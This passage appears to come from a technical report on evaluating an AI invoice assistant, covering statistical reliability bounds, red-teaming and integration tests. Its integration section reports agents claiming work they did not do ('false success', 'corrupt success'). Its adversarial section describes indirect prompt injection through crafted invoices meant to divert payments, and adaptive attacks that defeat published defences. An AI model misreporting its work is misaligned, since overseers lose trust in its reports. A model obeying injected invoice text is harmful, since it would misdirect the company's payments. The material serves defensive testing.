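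Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to the whole approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software doesn't wear out like a mechanical part and that its chance of success is rarely the same on every run. Their example is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times, then fails when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. Standards bodies also disagree. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts statistical evidence about software, while the aviation standard DO-178C says that the available methods of predicting reliability don't give results that deserve confidence.

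The usual reply, which Daniels and Tudor also report, is that the program may be deterministic but nobody knows when it will receive an input that makes it fail, so probability applies to its failures. This argument works well for reading invoices, where most of the uncertainty is about which documents arrive, but less well for the payment server, whose behaviour depends on stored records, the date and other requests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the middle position that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

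### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis includes what the engineers knew before the test, which the bounds so far ignore. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the claim is true. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 298 runs without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. This is almost the same sample size as before.

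Few assessors could defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can justify, and the result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

For R2, suppose the assessor has earlier evidence that makes them 50% sure the error rate is at most 0.1%, and has no further opinion. The most pessimistic prior puts half the probability at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that still counts as "at most 0.1%". It puts the other half just above 1%, where a system violates R2 but is as likely as possible to produce a clean record. After n clean runs, the confidence that R2 holds is

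0.5 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ).

This takes 326 clean runs to reach 95%. An assessor who starts 75% sure needs only 204, and one who starts 10% sure needs 569. Earlier evidence can therefore replace some testing, but only if it justifies the starting figure.

Cautious assumptions can also require far more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much testing would give a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 requests without failure. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 runs without a failure are enough. When they keep only a few of that prior's features and assume the worst about the rest, they need about 39,000 to 47,000. A single failure raises that range to about 52,000 to 63,000.

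Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do after a failure. They cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the calculation, and assume that the repair made the software no more reliable, than to fix the fault and start counting again from zero.

### Why a clean record can lower confidence

An assessor may also doubt that the runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the calculation by using a model with two unknowns, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The runs are independent if λ equals x, while a larger λ means that failures come in clusters, and so do successes. Before testing, the assessor states how likely each case is.

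Their method gives a strange result for R2. Suppose the assessor who is 75% sure that the error rate is at most 0.1% also assigns a 5% probability to the runs being positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the correlated system has an error rate just above 1% and λ is 1, so every run has the same outcome as the first. Such a system has about a 99% chance of a clean record, however long the test lasts. A good system with independent runs and an error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of processing 3,000 invoices without a mistake.

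At first, clean runs raise confidence because they are evidence against the possibility that the system violates R2 and its runs are independent. Later they mostly support the pessimistic explanation. The lowest justifiable confidence in R2 peaks at about 90.5% after 360 clean runs, short of 95%, then falls to 85% after 1,000 and 43% after 3,000. Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall when they analyse a safety system for a nuclear power plant.

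Perfect correlation is a crude way to describe two common worries, that the test cases may be easier than real ones and that the scoring may be missing failures. In either case, more of the same testing produces more successes without showing that the system is reliable.

A few failures among the successes can rule out the pessimistic explanation that every run had the same outcome as the first. Once a failure has occurred, a long run of later successes is more likely to come from a low failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that confidence can then eventually approach certainty, whereas it would decline with an entirely clean record. The paper's example is the claim that a fleet of self-driving cars has at most one fatal event in 10⁸ miles.

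Each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor is at least as confident that runs are positively correlated as that the system is very reliable, a few isolated failures permanently reduce the lowest justifiable confidence to zero. Failures help only in long tests, and only by removing a suspicion that the assessor couldn't otherwise dismiss.

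The decline also disappears if the software may have no faults. A faultless program is certain to produce a clean record, so a long run of successes never counts against that possibility. Having no faults is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, and perhaps for the few lines of code that enforce R1, but not for a language model reading smudged scans.

These are worst-case figures, and a company could reasonably consider them too severe, but they show how much a small doubt can matter. In one calculation by Salako and Zhao, 100,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000 at 99% confidence if the assessor is certain that the runs are independent. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of only 0.35% to positive correlation, the bound rises to one in ten. Salako and Zhao suggest gathering separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations. For R2, the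 testers could include difficult invoices as often as they occur in practice and plant some wrong amounts to check that the scoring catches them.

### How low a rate testing can show

The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, which limits the reliability that testing can demonstrate in practice. In the classic discussion, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warn that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall writing it in response to requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

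Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 10⁹ hours of testing for an aircraft system. Demanding 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour roughly triples that figure. IEC 61508 likewise requires 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10⁹ for 99%, according to a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run for two hours, let alone for years.

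Testing can demonstrate much less demanding reliability targets. The backup safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach puts the limit of valid random testing at around that failure rate and describes one in 1,000 as more realistic in many cases.

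The limit matters for ordinary businesses too. To show by testing that fewer than one payment in a million goes to the wrong account, the company would need about three million payments with no such error. At 200 invoices a day, that would take 41 years without a change to the software, and the vendor will replace the language model long before then.

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. But Salako and Muhammad point out that a conservative analysis at the level of aircraft systems needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result, so the assessor must be able to justify them.

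### Proposals to certify AI by statistical bounds

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use statistical bounds as certificates for high-risk AI. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without putting a number on it. In their proposal, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and the range of input variations the system must tolerate. They compare this to setting a speed limit, since both accept some remaining harm, and insist that engineers cannot derive the maximum probability from the system itself. The developer then has to show that the system's failure probability stays within the limit.

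For the second step they propose two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to a neural network's internal workings. Applied to a network that recognises pedestrians, the procedure is as follows:

1. The tester draws a random sample of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. RoMA makes many small random changes to each image, such as glare or sensor noise, and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
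3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if necessary transforms them to fit one.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that a random change would push a wrong answer over a set confidence threshold.
5. gRoMA averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin of error. The network passes if the total does not exceed the authority's limit.

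The curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. In earlier tests on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

That is impressive for estimating ordinary failure rates, but an error of 1% would be enormous for Levy and Perl's example, an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve. A realistic sample has no data that far out, so no test of fit can confirm that the curve is accurate there. With language models, the scores often fail the normality test when the changes are random typing errors. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still accurate to 0.17% in one comparison, but they accept that they lose the formal guarantee.

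The margin of error is another obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the data. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Establishing R2's limit of 1% at 95% confidence with this inequality requires 14,979 invoices even if none contains an error, compared with 299 under the clean-record formula. A limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Levy and Perl call such bounds "notoriously conservative". Their braking example explains the procedure but does not certify a real system.

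The certificate is also based only on images that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable those correct answers are. RoMA does not cover deliberate attacks.

A more basic objection is that every bound in this section depends on the distribution from which the testers sampled. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling may miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly, and that a material change in operating conditions invalidates the certificate. They would monitor the system in use and switch to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range.

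But the error rate can change even when every input stays within that range. Suppose the invoice assistant misreads 0.2% of digital PDFs and 5% of paper scans. If scans make up 10% of invoices, the overall error rate is 0.68% and R2 holds. If a few large suppliers go back to paper and the share of scans rises to 30%, the rate becomes 1.64%, although the assistant reads each type of document as accurately as before. A company that has measured the two rates separately can recalculate the total when the mix changes, which is a good reason to set a minimum sample for each type before the test begins.

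## Adversarial tests

Sampling measures how well the assistant handles the invoices that normally arrive. R3 concerns invoices that somebody has written to divert a payment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working. (In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get round the system's rules.) Red teams look for such weaknesses by attacking the system themselves.

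### One success and many failures

Under R3, invoice text can never change the payee account. A single crafted invoice that makes the assistant prepare a payment to the wrong account therefore refutes R3 for that version of the system, however many other attempts failed. The log of that success is evidence of a violation even if the attack never works again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition, and many no longer worked even on the model they had originally broken.

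A failed search for weaknesses is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that testing cannot prove that a defence is robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one.

That likelihood can be surprisingly low. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI attackers made 400 runs against a computer system that the experimenters knew to be vulnerable. An attacker built on Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of runs, and one built on GPT-4o-mini in 56%. Suppose the company is 50% sure that its assistant has a weakness, and a search that would find it 56% of the time finds nothing. The probability of a weakness falls only to

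0.5 × 0.44 / (0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5) ≈ 31%.

With the searcher who finds the weakness 85% of the time, it would fall to 13%. The company could estimate its own testers' detection rate by planting a known weakness in a copy of the assistant, although the testers might still miss subtler weaknesses.

### Why attack counts are not random samples

Suppose testers put each of 300 published attacks into an invoice, and none changes the payee. With ordinary invoices, 300 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That bound would apply to attacks only if the 300 were a random sample of those the assistant will face. But people collected these attacks because they had worked on earlier systems, and the vendor may since have trained the model to resist them.

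The results of testing a model with a list of known attacks depend heavily on which model the attacks were developed against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models in the competition. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time.

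*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a definite meaning only relative to a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, how the attacker's goals are distributed, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The paper criticises a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study had used the best of 392 responses to each request for the new method, but only one response for the rival.

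If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Even if the 1% bound for R3 were valid, it would be useless against repeated attempts, because an attacker who succeeded 1% of the time and sent 300 invoices would have a 95% chance of diverting at least one payment.

Real attempts are not independent either. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests it ran in which attackers tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the chance must have differed widely between tasks.

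Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. In one experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 13.4% of new attacks in the early rounds most closely resembled a previous success, compared with the 9.3% expected by chance. So 10,000 failed attempts may represent far fewer than 10,000 different ideas.

Scoring errors can distort the counts further. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and an automated judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. R3 avoids this problem because a script can check the account on the draft payment against the supplier register.

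### Recording the search

When testers find no failures, the record has to include how hard they looked. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways their instructions varied. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from members of the public to security professionals.

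Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions alone matter. An AI attacker worked from 45 versions of five real instruction templates and made 22,500 attacks on five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm led to fewer. With only five templates, it is hard to separate the effects of examples, definitions and length. They conclude that results reported without the instructions used are "uninterpretable".

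For R3, a usable record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Searchers | Two security engineers experienced in prompt injection, one accounts clerk |
| Instructions | Full text, with all examples |
| Access | Assistant's prompt and filter rules, but not the model's internal weights |
| Feedback | Draft payment visible after every attempt |
| Effort | 120 hours over three weeks, 6,000 attempts, 9,000 euros |
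| Tools | Automated search program, with version and settings |
| Adaptation | Testers revised attacks after each failure and after studying the filter |
| Success criterion | Account on the draft payment differs from the register |
| Result | No success |

The attacker's knowledge of a defence can change the result considerably. Against one defence, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. Security testers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. This is reasonable for the invoice assistant too, because a former employee might know its design.

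Sometimes the most useful result of an adversarial test is how much effort the attack took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's red-team lead, gives times of about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. These times concern harmful requests to chat models, so they can't be used to predict how long R3 would withstand an attack.

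### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker chooses each new attempt using the responses to earlier ones and whatever is known about the defences. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the rate for one defence rose from 2% to 96%. The testers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

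One of their comparisons closely matches the R3 example. A standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. An adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries per success. A system that withstands 300 attacks from a fixed list could therefore still be broken by an adaptive attacker within hours.

Other tests found gaps of varying size. CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and measured them on tasks they had held back. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) examined defences for agents that use websites, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) examined guards against jailbreaks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a defence against instructions in untrusted text and found the smallest gap.

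| Source | Target | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | SnapGuard, on one web agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| *Self-Evolving Defense* | Jailbreak guard | Near zero | About one in three |
| *Composable Trust for Language Models* | Text-based defence | 6% | 13% |

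The last result warrants some caution because the adaptive test covered only 30 scenarios with a budget of 10, but it fits an old pattern. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how adaptive attacks defeated ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, then seven of nine defences accepted at one conference, and later another thirteen.

Some designs do better because they limit what untrusted text can affect. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, none of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action succeeded. Twelve attempts would be weak evidence alone, but the system also had a hard limit on authority. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted material, because most of the researchers' attacks would have been bound to fail against them. They note that such defences suit only some tasks.

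Paying invoices is probably one of those tasks. If server code copies the account number from the register, an invoice can't supply a new one. An attacker could still try to get the assistant to choose the wrong supplier, so the red team should focus on that.

### Human, automated and mixed red teams

The evidence on whether manual or automated attacks succeed more often at first appears contradictory. Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 30 challenges on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only manually.

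Much of the disagreement comes from measuring automated search against a crowd in one case and against individuals in the other. Only three people attempted all 29 of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So one automated searcher can match or beat many individuals, while a large crowd still finds attacks it misses. The search also ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people attempted each one. In the Dreadnode data, users chose their own methods, and those who could write attack programs may have been more skilled. Both data sets predate the current generation of models, which may make better automated attackers.

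Searching for attacks in several ways can improve coverage. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a simple automated agent found nothing in 180 seconds, while three simple agents with 60 seconds each found three verified attacks. A more elaborate agent reported 26 findings, of which five were verified attacks, all of one type. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports 75% success with human-devised attacks, 78% with machine-proposed attacks and at least 82% with both. But in Mulla and colleagues' data, users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The users who combined methods may have done so because the challenge was hard.

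Automation is much cheaper per attempt. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 7,727 trials in about three hours, for work that it says usually takes weeks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives a generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack. By comparison, the competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 each before the organisers' own costs. The targets were different, so the comparison is rough. Cost per success is also a poor measure for R3, where the first success decides the result. People can still be faster on some problems, and Mulla and colleagues found that successful manual attackers were up to 5.2 times faster.

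An automated search is easier to repeat on every new version than a human team's exercise, because its settings and budget can stay the same, while a human team learns from each exercise and may lose members between them. But the same settings can still produce different searches. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the GPT-4o-mini attacker took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The Gemini attacker was more consistent, but it never reused stolen credentials, so repeating it would keep missing any attack that depends on them.

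*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a hybrid approach in which automation supplements human expertise. For R3, the company could run automated searches at every change and bring in human experts before launch and after major changes. Any attack the searches or experts find can then become a deterministic check.

### Red-team findings as pass marks

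Like the threshold for R2, a pass mark commits the company to a decision before it sees the results. Without one, a manager under pressure to launch can dismiss an awkward finding as unrealistic. Requiring the test would also make more developers look for adversarial failures. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found that tests rarely targeted such failures.

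Success rates can also help buyers choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues this from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 models, but success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the ranking stayed fairly stable.

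An absolute pass mark can hide weaknesses. In the same data, a limit of 1% would have passed Opus 4.5, although attackers broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in deployment, because effort was uneven and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The attackers also knew more about each task than most real attackers would.

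The company could easily lower the attack success rate without making the system safer, by hiring weaker testers, shortening the exercise or adding hopeless attempts to the total. A developer who knows the attacks in advance can also train the model to resist exactly those. Red teaming also helps discover problems that nobody had thought of, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that not all red teaming can or should produce a measurement.

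These objections are strong against a percentage, but less so against a required minimum search. For R3, the company could require testers with full knowledge of the defences to search for at least 120 hours, adapting their attacks as they go. Any successful attack would fail the system, and the company would use success rates only to compare versions under the same conditions. Poor testers could still miss weaknesses after 120 hours, so the company should first check that its testers can find a planted one.

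## Integration tests of the assembled system

In the invoice system, R1 depends mainly on the payment server, R2 on the part that reads amounts, and R3 on the part that chooses the account. R4 depends on the connections between the parts, because it requires the payment, approval and ledger to agree.

### Faults between the parts

Every part can pass its own tests and the assembled system can still fail. Some examples:

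| Connection | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant sends amounts in euros, but the payment server reads them as cents and pays 72 euros instead of 7,200. |
| Permissions | In testing, the assistant had its own restricted account. In production, it runs under a clerk's login, which can approve payments. |
| Retrieval | A search of the supplier register returns a company with a similar name, and the assistant pays that company. |
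| Approval | The approval screen leaves out the currency, and the clerk approves 7,200 dollars as 7,200 euros. |
| Timing | A supplier changes its bank account after the assistant drafts the payment but before the clerk approves it. |
| People | The assistant writes such tidy summaries that the clerk stops opening the invoices. |

Zheng and colleagues argue that uncertainty and assumptions can also get lost at every boundary between components. For example, the assistant may be unsure whether a smudged figure is 1,250 or 1,520 euros, but the clerk's screen shows only "1,250.00". Zheng and colleagues recommend that each component pass on its uncertainty and report "unknown" when it can't tell.

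An agent's early mistakes can be hard to trace. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that an agent may misunderstand an instruction in its first step and carry on for dozens more before anything visibly goes wrong. Conventional programs often stop with an error message where they fail, but an agent can finish normally with a wrong result.

The approval step protects the company only if the clerk actually checks the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on documenting what banks' agents may do, points out that an agent has more autonomy than the official policy states if people approve its proposals as a formality. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice incorrect proposals planted among ordinary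 ones. The test system blocks the planted proposals before they take effect.

Human checks of an AI tool's output can fail. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 US appeals court decision about a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI legal tool. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations, and the lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

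### Running an end-to-end test

For R4, a test with one invoice could run as follows:

1. The testers build a copy of the live system with the same model, prompts, permissions and time limits, and connect its payment server to a simulated bank.
2. They reset the databases and save a snapshot of them.
3. They write down the expected outcome: one payment of 7,200 euros to the account in the register, one human approval for that payment and amount, one matching ledger entry, and no other changes.
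4. They email the invoice to the assistant. One of the company's own clerks handles the approval.
5. The system logs every tool call, reply and approval, with the time of each.
6. When the run ends, a script reads the payment, approval and ledger records directly. It compares them with one another and with the expected outcome, then looks for any other difference from the snapshot.
7. Another script checks the order of events in the log.

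Further runs introduce faults, such as a late reply from the bank, an outdated register entry or a clerk who answers the next day. Hsu and colleagues include all three kinds of problem in the scenarios a test plan should cover.

The script in step 6 ignores the assistant's closing message, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success".

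### Scoring the sequence of actions

Correct final records don't establish that the run was acceptable. Suppose the assistant tells the clerk that it has searched for an earlier payment of the same invoice, but the log contains no such search. The final records are still correct because there was no earlier payment. If the invoice had been a duplicate, skipping the search would have cost the company 7,200 euros.

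Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that a benchmark counts as a success even though it contains a violation. They check the log for contradictions between the data an agent read and what it reported, between the policy and what the agent said about it, between the policy and what the agent did, and between what the agent claimed to have done and what it did. They tested three agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service. Depending on the agent and the setting, 27% to 78% of the successful runs were corrupt. Excluding them lowered the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts from a range of 18% to 58% to a range of 2% to 24%.

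Some of these violations are mild, such as leaving a customer's direct question unanswered. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents under test. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand, but the overall percentages still depend on the AI judge.

Ordinary code can judge whether an agent followed rules about order and access. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks on an agent's log that can detect, for example, that the agent changed a record too early. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none followed the procedures with very high reliability. *GroundEval* (2026) scores whether an agent was allowed to see the evidence it used and whether that evidence existed at the time. It relies on observable actions because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

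The rules must also allow for different correct routes. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluations that compare each run with a single reference path, because they penalise an agent for solving the task another way. The invoice assistant, for example, can look up the supplier before or after it reads the amount. For R4, three rules are enough: the assistant searches for an earlier payment before drafting a new one, the server releases the same amount that the clerk approved, and it releases that amount once. According to Huo and colleagues, developers inspect agents' logs while debugging but rarely turn those inspections into automatic tests.

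### Combining results from separate tests

End-to-end runs are slow, so the company might try to combine results from tests of separate parts instead. Suppose the assistant extracts the wrong amount from 1% of invoices, and clerks in a separate trial notice 90% of wrong amounts. Multiplying 1% by the 10% that clerks miss suggests that only 0.1% of invoices lead to a wrong payment.

But the clerks see only payments above 5,000 euros. If 80% of invoices are smaller and errors are equally common at all amounts, 0.8% of invoices lead to a wrong payment that no clerk sees. A clerk misses the error in another 0.02%. The total is 0.82%, about eight times the estimate.

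Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the general problem as a non-composition principle. Let Warr(C) mean that the evidence for an inference C is good enough for its declared use, and let C₂ ∘ C₁ be the combined inference that draws C₁ first and then C₂. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

In words, good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't automatically amount to good evidence for the chain.

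To find the gaps, Reynolds describes the cases at each end of an inference with a five-field record. The object is the system or workflow that evaluators tested. The population is the rule that determines which cases count, and the conditions are the settings in which the test ran. The outcome is what evaluators measured. The period covers both the system version and the span of time. For the two invoice studies, the records might look like this:

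| Field | Extraction test | Clerk trial |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Amounts extracted by the assistant | Amounts on the approval screen |
| Population | Random sample of all invoices | Payments above 5,000 euros |
| Conditions | Normal mix of PDFs and scans | A quiet week, with the clerks aware of the trial |
| Outcome | Amount differs from the invoice | Clerk notices a planted error |
| Period | March, before a model update | June, after the update |

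The studies' results can be combined only if the cases the extraction result covers match the cases the clerk trial starts from in every field, or if separate evidence accounts for the difference. Here the populations differ, and that alone invalidates the calculation. The planted errors may also be easier to notice than the assistant's own.

### Links that never meet

Reynolds's first counterexample involves two sound results on AI for legal research. In the first, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts with each question. In the second, from a separate study of an application that finds its own sources, reviewing lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in the application's drafts.

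Now suppose that on 20% of requests the application misses a controlling case, meaning one that the court would have to follow. The citations it does give are genuine, and the review procedure doesn't tell the lawyers to look for missing cases, so one fifth of the finished memos contain a serious defect. Multiplying 90% by 99% to get 89% doesn't measure how many memos are correct, because the benchmark didn't test the search for sources and the review study counted only fabricated citations. To detect missing cases, the firm could prepare its own list of controlling cases for each request and check the final memos against it.

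Reynolds argues that something similar happened with real products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucination by relying on trusted content. Both companies' products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the results to a language model. The vendors inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of the database.

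In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested complete legal research products on more than 200 preregistered legal queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries. All the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval seems to have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them.

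A genuine citation can accompany a false claim. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who doesn't exist, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

The percentages apply to products from March to May 2024, and both vendors have since released newer ones. LLRX reports that the vendors disputed the findings and that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues wrote some queries to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't estimate the error rate in a law firm's daily work. They do show that the advertised conclusion didn't follow from the products' design.

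### Links that meet but do not pass on support

In Reynolds's other counterexample, all five fields match, and several systems draft memos for the same requests. Systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects across all the systems. It seems safe to conclude that a high-scoring system will leave very few defects after review.

That conclusion fails if high-scoring systems mostly omit cases, which reviewers tend to miss, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft and Z the state of the final memo. The correct prediction is

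P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible draft states d. The review study estimates only P(Z | D), an average over all systems. An evaluator can safely use this average if the benchmark score provides no further information about the final memo once the draft state is fixed. Otherwise the prediction is right only if the errors happen to cancel.

With some invented numbers, the average can even reverse the ranking:

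| Per 1,000 memos | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 300 | 100 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 294 | 66 |
| Defects that remain | 6 | 34 |
| Remaining defects predicted from the 90% average | 30 | 10 |

Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 defects, so the 90% catch rate is correct. But the system with the better benchmark score leaves almost six times as many defects in the final memos.

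Reynolds accepts the objection that "defect" was too coarse an outcome, and that separate entries for omitted cases and invented citations would have exposed a mismatch in the record. Reynolds considers adding them a legitimate repair, but someone must first suspect that review works differently on the two kinds of defect, and the original study must have recorded them separately. Comparing records is enough to find links that don't connect at all.

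### Composition, convergence and replacement

Reynolds distinguishes three ways studies can be related. In composition, the conclusion of one study supplies a premise for the next, as the extraction test was supposed to do for the clerk trial. In convergence, several studies independently support the same claim. For example, an extraction test and an accountant's audit of past payments might both suggest that amounts are accurate. In replacement, direct evidence from the intended setting makes the longer inference unnecessary.

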